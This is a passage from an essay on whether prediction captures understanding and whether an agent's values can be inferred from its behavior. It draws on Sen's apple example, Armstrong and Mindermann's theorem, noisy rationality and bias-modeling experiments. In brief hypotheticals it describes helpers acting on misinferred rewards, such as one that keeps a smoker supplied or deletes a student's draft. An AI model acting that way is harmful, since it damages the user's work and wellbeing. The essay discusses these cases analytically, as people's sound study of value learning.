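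This makes it hard to defend *Verstehen* as a test, but Yamagishi's experiment is a good argument for using it as a source of hypotheses, and the experiment would also pass Watts's test. The remaining disagreement is over a prediction. Watts expects most explanations that survive strict testing to be unsatisfying, while Turco and Zuckerman expect understanding and predictive success to go together.

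### The Fragile Families Challenge

Matthew Salganik and colleagues organized the Fragile Families Challenge to test how accurately teams could predict life outcomes from rich data without having to explain them. They published the results in 2020. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of families in 20 large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, 160 teams submitted predictions of six outcomes, including eviction and layoff. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

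One of the outcomes was the child's average school grade at age 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, report that the teams had 12,942 items of information about each child's life up to age nine, and the later grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The measure of success was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

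where $y_i$ is a child's actual grade, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted grade and $\bar{y}$ is the average grade in the training data. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for every child scores 0. The best entry scored 0.19, which means that its typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from always predicting the average. Scores for the other five outcomes were also low.

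To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues split the expected error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

Here $X$ is everything recorded about a child, $Y$ is the grade and $\hat{f}(X)$ is the prediction. The first part comes from children who look identical in the data but get different grades, and no algorithm can remove it without different data. The second part is the algorithm's failure to learn the average grade of children with the same data. Adding survey questions could reduce the first part but increase the second. Even if all 12,942 items were yes-or-no questions, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

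The team then conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children who had done much better or much worse than the best algorithm predicted, and they did not tell the main interviewer which were which. Some of the events they heard about had happened after the algorithm's last data were collected. The father of a girl they call Bella died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school, and during the term used to test the prediction he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs.

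The survey could have recorded other facts, but it missed them or recorded them crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but that answer did not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant.

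The researchers did not find a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The interviews also don't show how much of the error came from each source, or whether these explanations are correct. The families gave the explanations years later, knowing how things had turned out, and they are the kind of satisfying story that Watts distrusts. Some children keep up their grades after losing a father, and Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events *may* have caused the surprising results. A stronger test would record deaths, helpful neighbors and similar factors for a new group of children, and check whether the predictions improve.

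Still, Bella's story is a problem for anyone who measures understanding by prediction. If it is true, it explains her grades quite well, yet nobody could have predicted them when she was nine. Prediction can also succeed without an explanation. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better, but cautions that this success does not reveal what connects the essays with the outcomes.

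### Letting interpretation choose the variables

Some political scientists use interpretation to decide what to measure and statistics to check whether it matters. Many methodologists consider this incoherent, and two of them have called a researcher's philosophical position "a skin, not a sweater", meaning that it can't be changed at will. In *Combining Interpretivist and Positivist Approaches in Social Science Research*, English and Nielsen (2024) reply that a researcher can consider many possible meanings at one stage of a project and settle on one at another. They argue that people's ideas are real and have effects, so researchers can treat them as variables once they have worked out what the ideas are.

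One of their examples is Nielsen's own book *Deadly Clerics* (2017), about why some Muslim clerics turn to preaching violent jihad. Earlier research had often treated these clerics as fighters or terrorists. Nielsen noticed that they saw themselves as academics. They called themselves teachers, boasted about how often others cited them and posed for photographs in front of full bookshelves. He therefore compared them with other clerics instead of with other militants, and used a computer to score the clerics' writings for jihadist content. He also recorded details that he believed no earlier regression on jihadists had included, such as whether a cleric had a doctorate in the Islamic sciences or listed memorizing the Qur'an on his CV.

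Nielsen argued that clerics turn to jihad when they fail to get the scholarly careers they want, and he found that those with weaker academic networks were more likely to preach it. His interpretation could have failed this test, so it is better supported than an explanation that merely fits the facts. But the finding is a correlation, since no one could assign clerics to careers at random. A cleric may also both resent his lost career and sincerely believe in the cause, and a pattern across many clerics does not show which of these reasons he acted on, which is Davidson's question.

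## Could a perfect predictor of behavior still be wrong about values?

Nielsen had little more than writings and CVs to go on, and he could not tell which reason motivated a particular cleric. But even an observer who knew everything a person does, and would do in any situation, might be unable to tell what that person values. Economics has a small version of this problem.

### The last apple

In an example by the economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, a guest at a dinner table can take an apple from the fruit basket or take nothing. If there are two apples she takes one, but if only one is left she takes nothing. Most people see at once that she is being polite. Yet her choices break one of the weakest rules in the formal theory of choice, known as Chernoff's condition. Under this rule, someone who picks an option from a long menu should still pick it from a shorter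 menu that contains it. For example, a diner who picks the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should also pick it when the orange is gone. If $x$ is taking nothing, $y$ is one apple, $z$ is the other, and $C$ gives what the guest chooses from each menu, then

$$C(\{x,y,z\}) = \{y\} \quad\text{but}\quad C(\{x,y\}) = \{x\}$$

The rule matters in revealed preference theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, though economists have mostly not gone that far. If a person's choices obey a few rules of consistency, an economist can build a single ranking of the options that accounts for every choice. The guest's choices yield no such ranking, because she chooses an apple over nothing on one occasion and nothing over an apple on the other. Sen argued that nobody can determine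 whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He did not conclude that the guest was irrational.

The same pattern can come from very different concerns. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. In an older example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders fish when the choice is fish or steak, then switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. He trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak, and he thinks only good restaurants serve snails. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (Baccelli, 2013) describes a liberal reader under an authoritarian regime who reads the official newspaper as long as he could have read a dissident one, but refuses to read it once the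 dissident paper is no longer available.

All of these cases look the same when written in letters, because adding $z$ moves the choice from $x$ to $y$. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the menu matters for different reasons. The guest's concern is about the menu itself, since nobody can identify "the last apple" without it. The diner just wants a good steak, and he uses the menu to judge how likely he is to get one. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell whether they came from manners, caution or protest.

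One way economists make the guest's choices consistent again is to describe her options more fully, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different options. Baccelli gives the example of a polite cake-lover who always takes the second-largest slice. He seems to change his mind whenever a larger slice is added, but his choices are consistent if we describe the slices by rank. Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalize this method but concede that it does not answer Sen, because an economist has to know what the person cares about to know which descriptions to use. The guest's rule might cover all fruit, only apples, or only mangoes when older people are at the table.

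Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead write the norm as a list of forbidden choices, such as "the apple, when it is the only one". They require only that the guest choose the best option the norm allows. This gives her a stable ranking, in which an apple is better than nothing. But they place almost no restriction on what the list may contain. If an economist puts everything the guest did not choose on the list, the guest's choices will fit the theory however odd they are. They will even fit a ranking on which she is indifferent between all options. Bossert and Suzumura do not recommend such a list, but the guest's choices alone don't show that it is the wrong one.

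The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable", though he acknowledges that others have challenged this. Baccelli takes a milder view. He thinks that rational choices do obey Chernoff's condition once we describe the options as the chooser sees them, but that describing them this way requires knowing something about her preferences. He imagines a twin of the guest who has the same beliefs and makes the same choices but doesn't care about manners, so the twin's choices don't make sense even though the guest's do.

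A naturalist can reply that two choices are very little evidence. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) tells a story about a guest, Mike, who leaves the last apple on the plate but accepts it when the host hands it to him. When the drunkest guest hands it to him and shouts "to hell with good manners", he declines. His options are an apple or nothing each time, and we learn more from each response about what is holding him back. We could also watch whether he takes the last apple when he is alone in the kitchen. So Sen's example leaves open whether a *complete* record of someone's choices, in every possible situation, would be enough to learn their values.

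### When the machine already knows everything a person would do

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that a machine knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching. They ask whether the machine can work out what the person wants.

They write $\pi$ for the person's policy, $R$ for a reward function with values between −1 and 1, and $p$ for a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behavior if

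$$p(R) = \pi$$

The machine is given the policy $\pi$ and has to find the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in the first half of their Theorem 1 that for every $\pi$ and every $R$, there is a $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

So behavior does not rule out any reward function, not even one on which the guest hates apples and wants to be rude. The other half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. A perfectly rational planner can produce any policy given the right rewards, so behavior cannot rule out that the guest is perfectly rational either.

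Armstrong and Mindermann call some compatible pairs degenerate, because they fit the behavior without explaining it. They construct three:

- The *indifferent* planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Its partner is a reward function that is zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The *greedy* planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.
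- The *anti-greedy* planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so the person always does what she least wants.

The table applies these to the dinner guest and adds two accounts that a sensible observer might give. In the first, she is courteous. An apple gives her a reward of 0.5, and the rudeness of taking the last one subtracts 0.8. In the second, she is shy. She would like the last apple just as much and would not think it rude to take it, but she never dares. The last column shows what a helper would do if it acted for her and tried to maximize her reward.

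| Account of the guest | Take the last apple | Leave the last apple | Take one of two | Leave both | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Leaves the last apple, takes one of two |
| Shy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Takes an apple both times |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Leaves the last apple, takes one of two |
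| Both signs reversed | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Takes the last apple, leaves both when there are two |

All five accounts predict that the guest will take an apple if there are two and leave the apple if only one remains. The greedy planner picks the higher number in each situation and the anti-greedy planner picks the lower one, and both do what she does. But how the helper acts depends on which account it believes, and if it believes the last account, it will always do the opposite of what she does.

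Here the greedy account leads to the same help as the courteous one, but the two lead to different help when the guest makes a mistake. If she reaches for an apple without seeing that it is rotten inside, a helper that believes she is courteous and likes only sound apples will stop her, but one that believes the greedy account will let her eat it, because on that account whatever she does is what she wants.

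Telling the two sensible accounts apart is harder than dismissing the degenerate ones. An inverse reinforcement learning program that treats every mistake as random would infer that the guest prefers to leave the last apple. If she wants the apple but is too shy to take it, the program will be wrong, and data from another hundred dinners will increase its confidence, because shyness is a consistent bias that does not average out like random error.

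The same difficulty arises when somebody has influenced the behavior. A person's policy includes what she does after seeing a manipulative advertisement. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that two compatible pairs can both predict that she buys the product. In one, she is rational and has a new desire for it, while in the other, she wants what she always wanted and the advertisement pushed her into acting against it.

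### Earlier ambiguities

Researchers had long known that inverse reinforcement learning does not give a unique answer. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh sorted the known problems into two groups, both milder than this one.

Some reward functions that predict the same behavior differ only in their choice of scale, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. If we double every reward, or add 10 to all of them, the best course of action stays the same. This does no harm, because the person's order of preference doesn't change either.

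Others arise because the person has not faced enough different situations. If a guest has only chosen between an apple and nothing, nobody can tell from her choices whether she prefers apples to pears. But an experimenter can offer her a pear. If she always chooses what is best for her, watching her in enough different environments will show which she prefers.

The apple table is ambiguous because the observer doesn't know how well the shy guest chooses, so watching her in new situations may not help. If the observer offers her a pear, her response can again be explained either by what she wants or by a failure to act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. The comparison is a little loose, because whether the guest is shy seems to be a fact about her, and a helper needs to know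 it before anyone asks what ought to be done.

### How much could go wrong?

To measure the harm, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one available. If the helper follows a policy $\sigma$ and the person's reward function is $R$, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\sigma}$$

where $V_R^{\sigma}$ is the total reward that the helper can expect to obtain and $V_R^{*}$ is the highest total that any policy could obtain. They borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied machines that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy $\sigma$ the helper follows,

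$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\sigma',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma',R)$$

There is always some reward function on which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Let $R$ be the reward function with the widest gap $M$ between the best policy and the worst. If the helper's policy is within $M/2$ of the best, it is at least $M/2$ from the worst, and reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best. So the helper loses at least $M/2$ on either $R$ or $-R$, and behavior does not rule out either one.

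Suppose the helper's only decision is whether to take the last apple for the guest. At worst, the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so a mistake loses 2. A helper that tosses a coin therefore has an expected loss of at most 1. According to the bound, no helper can guarantee a smaller expected loss, even if it has studied everything the guest has ever done.

This is a worst case. A real helper could do much better than a coin flip if it knew that some reward functions were far more likely than others, but it would have to get that knowledge from something other than the guest's behavior.

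### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

This result is not very surprising so far, because people can always invent absurd explanations that fit the facts. Scientists usually deal with them by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any five points, but if the points lie on a straight line, scientists would normally choose the line. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this rule does not work for inferring values from behavior.

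They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, it needs only an instruction to ignore the reward function. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

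The sensible explanation, which describes the guest's wishes and biases, probably takes more bits than the indifferent pair. Suppose the shortest program for her whole policy has a million bits, the indifferent pair adds 100 bits to that, and the sensible explanation adds 150. Under the usual weighting by length, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. The sensible explanation is 50 bits longer, so the machine will assign the indifferent pair about a quadrillion times the probability.

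Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer, and they give several reasons. One is that biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to state how strong such effects are for every kind of purchase. Another reason is that judgments about what is rational vary. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and in another study people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. An account that fits one observer's judgments therefore contains information about that observer that is not in the observed person's policy.

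People have suggested other measures of simplicity to avoid this result. One counts a program's running time as well as its length, because the greedy planner wastes time checking every action, but a slightly cleverer program avoids that waste. Another requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out all three degenerate pairs. But a machine could treat the guest as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half. This would spread the complexity more evenly without explaining her any better.

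### Does the result survive criticism?

Theorem 1 is almost impossible to dispute, since its proof takes one line. The claim about simplicity is more open to attack, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede one weakness, which is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of the guest is the single character "0" and every other account is extremely long. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, meaning roughly those in which short programs can carry out the few steps from one pair to another, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This weakens the result as mathematics, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to learn values, because they would have to know which account is correct before they could design a language that favors it.

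A more serious objection concerns the conjecture. The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but they need not be the simplest. Perhaps the shortest program for the guest's policy first calculates what she wants and then simulates how she pursues it. The indifferent planner would then contain that whole program plus an instruction to ignore the reward function, making it slightly longer than the true pair. Even ten extra bits would make the true pair about a thousand times more likely than the degenerate one.

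That would be a good answer if people's wants were in one part of them and their planning in another. Economists have had a similar dispute. Many who study biases try to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of mistakes from her choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes this approach and calls the model behind it "psychologically and philosophically problematic". If there is no separate set of wants inside a person, the shortest program for her behavior is unlikely to contain one. Nobody has shown what that program is for a human being, so the conjecture remains open.

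The pair with both signs reversed remains possible even if the conjecture is false. Engineers who design control systems often write programs that minimize a penalty, and these are about as long as programs that maximize a reward. Suppose a program for the guest's behavior assigns each action a number and picks the action with the lowest. The number could measure what she wants to avoid, or what she wants, in which case she always acts against her own wishes. The program is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from its length which description is right. Almost everyone would choose the first, I think rightly, but they would be assuming that people generally pursue what they want.

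Rival reward functions that predict the same behavior matter to a helper, although one could object that physicists also face rival theories that make the same predictions and are not troubled by them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a theory that makes exactly the same predictions as general relativity. No data will ever favor one over the other, and this has no practical importance, because a physicist can use either theory to make predictions. The same would be true of a helper if it only made predictions, but it also uses the reward function to decide what to do for the guest. If it picks the wrong one, it will treat her differently, even though its predictions were perfect.

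Looking inside the person's head may also seem like a way to settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand and stays in while Bob bets confidently. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure in her head and found that she estimated her chances from the cards and stayed in when they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

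This tells us more than watching what she does, but only if we know which part of the procedure stands for "the chance that I win", and the parts of a brain aren't labeled. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a further rule for inferring the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. If we accept such a rule, a brain scan could still make some accounts of Alice much less plausible.

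The most natural objection is that people infer each other's values from behavior all the time. Nearly everyone who watches the guest leave the last apple will say that she is being polite, and nobody will say that she is trying to make herself miserable. If behavior left her values so uncertain, we would expect observers to disagree wildly. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, cannot come from observation alone.

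This explains the agreement without refuting the theorem. It also fits the evidence that judgments of rationality vary, since people can agree that the guest likes apples and still disagree about whether she is courteous or shy. Their agreement does not prove them right, but there is a fairly good reason to trust it in ordinary cases, because the observers are people too and have left a last apple on the plate themselves, for reasons they knew.

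Asking the guest still requires such an assumption. Her policy includes everything she would say, so a perfect predictor would already predict her answer, "I didn't want to be greedy." The account with both signs reversed predicts the same answer. Treating that answer as evidence of what she wants means assuming that she is usually sincere and knows what she wants, at least about apples.

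## What must be added to behavior before values can be inferred?

A friend who sees the dinner guest leave the last apple interprets the choice using beliefs she already has about what people want and the mistakes they make. A machine needs some substitute for these beliefs. The least controversial addition is more observations of behavior, from more varied circumstances.

### More circumstances

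In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why regularities in people's behavior may break down when a government tries to exploit them. People's choices depend partly on what they expect, and their expectations depend on policy, so a new policy can change the regularity. The classic example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that unemployment $u$ really follows

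$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect, all in percent. For years inflation moves around 2% and everyone expects 2%. An economist who records only inflation and unemployment will find that $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ fits perfectly. He advises the government to hold inflation at 6%, which should bring unemployment down to 3%. But people come to expect 6%, and unemployment goes back to 5%.

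After Lucas's critique, many economists tried to estimate "deep" parameters, such as people's tastes, which should stay the same when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, noted that economists had done relatively little to test how much the critique matters in practice, and asked whether the deep parameters are in fact stable. Inferring tastes from behavior seems much like value learning, but Lucas treats people's decision rules as optimal, which a value learner cannot take for granted.

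Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its circumstances change must have learned what causes what. In their setting, someone intervenes on variables in the environment, and the agent knows what has changed. If the agent makes the best decision after every intervention, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects how well it does. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount $\delta$, the observer can still reconstruct an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$.

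The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of them.
- Its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success. A diagnosis usually qualifies, but a move in a game does not. Richens and Everitt included this condition mainly to simplify the proof and expect that the result holds without it.
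- The best decision must depend on what the environment is like.
- The observer must know the agent's utility function, which measures how good each outcome is for it.

Even then, there are rare exceptions in which a variable's effects happen to cancel out exactly.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. Suppose that giving a drug to an infected patient is worth 3, giving it to a healthy one is worth −1, and withholding it is worth 0. A doctor who maximizes expected value will prescribe the drug whenever she thinks the chance of infection is above one in four. She then learns that an earlier treatment has cured a random fraction $q$ of the patients. If a fraction $p$ had the infection at first, the chance that a patient is infected is now $(1-q)p$. If she stops prescribing once $q$ reaches 0.5, she must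 believe that $p$ was 0.5.

We could work this out only because we knew that the outcomes were worth 3 and −1 to her. Suppose $p$ really was 0.5, but she stops prescribing when $q$ reaches 0.2 and the true chance of infection is still 0.4. Two different explanations would lead to the same decisions. She may have the values we assumed but mistakenly believe that $p$ was only about 0.31. Or she may be right about the chance of infection but more worried about needless drugs, so that for her the benefit of treating an infected patient is only 1.5 times the harm of treating a healthy one.

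*General agents contain world models* (2025) discusses a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage that lets an observer infer an agent's beliefs and utility function together. But the theorem applies only to agents that satisfy certain axioms of rationality, so it would not help an observer infer the values of a doctor who makes mistakes.

A machine that predicted people well after every possible intervention would need a causal model of their behavior, which is more than many critics of prediction would expect it to have. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of a causal model of the environment, and for a machine that predicts people, the environment is the people. However, researchers usually test a predictive model on held-back records from the same circumstances, and a model can pass that test without representing the direction of causation.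 For example, records showing that people under stress smoke more are consistent with stress leading to smoking or with smoking leading to stress.

Even a perfect causal model of a person would not separate his values from his mistakes. Suppose such a model correctly predicts that a man will smoke more after a quarrel with his boss, less if the price doubles, and not at all when his daughter is in the room. It correctly identifies his craving and his concern for his daughter as causes of his behavior, but it does not indicate which of the two he would endorse on reflection. Observing him in more circumstances would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already allows for observing him in all of them.

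### Assuming that people mostly choose well

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Researchers call this noisy (or Boltzmann) rationality. A person chooses option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V(a)}$, where $V(a)$ is the option's value to them and $\beta$ is again their reliability. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so training a reward model on raters' picks relies on the same assumption about the raters.

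Suppose the man smokes on 90% of the occasions when he could. He is nine times as likely to smoke as to refrain, so

$$e^{\beta\,(V_{\text{smoke}} - V_{\text{refrain}})} = 9, \qquad V_{\text{smoke}} - V_{\text{refrain}} = \frac{\ln 9}{\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the program concludes that smoking is worth about 2.2 more to him than not smoking.

Assuming noisy rationality has advantages. If the program assumed perfect rationality, a single evening without a cigarette would contradict the idea that the man prefers to smoke. Under noisy rationality, that evening can be a mistake. The formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. And because $\beta$ is positive, it rules out the possibility that people do what they least want. The man's record alone does not rule this out, since with $\beta = -1$ the same 90% would mean that smoking is worth 2.2 *less* to him. So the sign of $\beta$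 is a normative assumption, though a very plausible one.

But the man may smoke every day while wishing he could quit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use such a smoker to show that a model can predict well and still fail to identify what a person values. A program that assumes noisy rationality treats his addiction as a preference, and a helper that relied on the program would keep him supplied with cigarettes. As with the shy guest, more data would only make the program more confident. A 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1.5 to 2.9 after 100 occasions and from 2.1 to 2.3 after 10,000.

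The assumption also fails for people who are still learning how to get what they want. A beginner who keeps losing his queen at chess does not want to lose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn. In one model, the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks toward zero. In the other, he gradually becomes noisily rational. The paper proves that some methods of inferring his preferences are guaranteed to work and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Both models assume that the learner gets better at pursuing what he wants, which may well be true of chess but is doubtful for smoking.

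### Modeling the mistakes

If we know how people go wrong, we can correct for it. Many people would take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, but would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30. Psychologists explain this by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is $d$ units of time away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ measures how impatient the person is. Suppose that a cigarette gives the smoker a pleasure worth 2 at once and a cough worth −6 nine hours later, and that $k$ is 1 when we measure time in hours. When he has the packet in his hand, smoking is worth $2 - 6/10 = 1.4$, so he lights up. Thirty hours earlier, the same cigarette was worth $2/31 - 6/40$, or about −0.09, so he planned not to smoke it. Without discounting it is worth −4. A program that knew about his impatience could therefore conclude from his smoking that he would be better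 off without it, while one that assumed noisy rationality would conclude the opposite.

Evans and colleagues built a program that considers many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how impatient they are and how randomly they choose. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them would probably have behaved as observed. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, not foreseeing that a donut store on the way will tempt her, and eats at the store instead. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. Her detour is especially good evidence of what she values, because she takes it to prevent a choice she would otherwise make later.

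The researchers then compared the program with people. After seeing two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, followed by Alice's or Beth's walk, 120 people gave the highest ratings to explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier trips, more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut store was open, or a simple preference. The program favored the same three kinds of explanation as they did. In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the cafe once, with a detour on the trip to the cafe. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought so.

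A 54% majority among 50 people is hard to distinguish from an even split, and the share of people who hold an opinion is different from a program's confidence in it. Alice and Beth are also fictional, so Evans and colleagues had no correct answer to check against, and they wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgment. Still, the experiment shows that people don't simply assume that someone likes best whatever she chooses most often.

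The program also depends on its designers' decision, made in advance, to treat impatience as a bias and the undiscounted values as what the person really wants. This seems right for the smoker, but less clearly so for someone who breaks a careful diet at a wedding, since she may think afterwards that she was right to enjoy herself.

A wrong model of a bias can do more harm than no model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take, as people usually do. A program that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that inference might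 delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

A biased person's behavior can even reveal more about her values than a rational person's would, if the observer models the bias correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), someone stands near a hole and could go for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell which one she wants. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but an observer who assumed she was rational would misunderstand her.

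Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. This is impossible without further assumptions, and they tested two. In one version, they first gave the program the person's goals for some tasks, and it learned the planner from those tasks. In the other, they gave it no goals. It started from a planner trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the goals together to fit the behavior. Both versions assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

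The "people" were twelve simulated characters moving around small mazes in which some squares gave rewards or penalties. They included a short-sighted character, an overconfident one, and versions of Alice and Beth. The researchers measured how much of the possible reward a helper could collect by relying on the program's inferred rewards, and how often the program correctly predicted a character's moves in mazes with rearranged walls.

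| Method | Reward a helper could collect (average over all characters) | Moves predicted (perfectly rational character) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% | 61% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 90% | 62% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting from a rational planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn planner and goals together, with no rational start | 3% | 72% |

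The last row is the most important. Without the rational start, the program predicted moves better than any of the others, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless to a helper. This is the impossibility theorem in practice, and it occurred without anyone looking for a perverse explanation. The program adjusted the planner and the rewards until they fitted the behavior, and nothing in that process favored meaningful rewards.

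Learning the planner helped on average, but Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged. Their neural network only approximated a planner. When the character was perfectly rational, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners recovered less than 90%. But the exact planner recovered only about 9% from a character who was rational apart from random errors, so it was a poor choice unless the assumption of perfect rationality was right. The researchers recommended combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases. They had tested only simple simulated characters, and they doubted that real people have the same biases in every kind of task.

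### Charity

Philosophers had faced a similar problem with language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language and beliefs are both unknown to him. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an interpreter who sees that a speaker accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining. If he knew either what she believed or what she meant, he could work out the other. Davidson's solution, quoted by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, was to find a method for "holding one factor steady while the other is studied".

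The method is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely reasonable and sees much the same world as he does. If she says "Es regnet" when it is raining near her, she probably believes that it is raining, so he can conclude that the sentence means "it is raining" and test this on other days. He doesn't have to assume she is always right, since what she says sometimes makes more sense if she has a false belief. Charity can also leave more than one reading open. If she calls emeralds "blue", she may use the word to mean green, or she may be wrong about the color of emeralds. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either reading as long as he kept to it.

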